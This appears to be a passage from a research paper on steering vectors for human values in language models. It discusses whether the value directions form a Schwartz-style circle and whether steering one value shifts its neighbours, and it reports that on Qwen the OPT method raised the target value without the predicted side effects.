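Agreement between the vectors' geometry and the effects of steering would be most convincing if the vectors and the behavioural test came from unrelated sources. For example, the vectors could be computed from arguments and tested on people's everyday requests for advice. If the vectors formed a circle, and steering along one made the model's answers express neighbouring values more and opposing values less, the answers would depend on a representation that several values share. A developer who strengthened one value could then predict the side effects on the rest.

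If the value directions form a circle but steering changes only the target value, the circle may come from the wording and topics of the example texts, or from differences that later layers don't use. A noisy test could give the same result, so the study would need enough questions to detect the shifts in neighbouring values expected from the cosines between directions.

Steering one value could also move its neighbours even though their directions are nearly perpendicular. Later layers can turn unrelated directions into similar answers, so two values may be linked at a later layer than the one where researchers computed the cosines. A poor fit to the circle at the earlier layer would then underestimate how closely the model connects the values.

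On Qwen, OPT raised the target value about as much as SAS did but hardly favoured the target's neighbours. Steering can therefore make a model more likely to choose answers that express one value without producing the pattern of side effects that Schwartz's theory predicts. Even if the model represents values in a circle, its behaviour does not have to follow that circle under every kind of steering.
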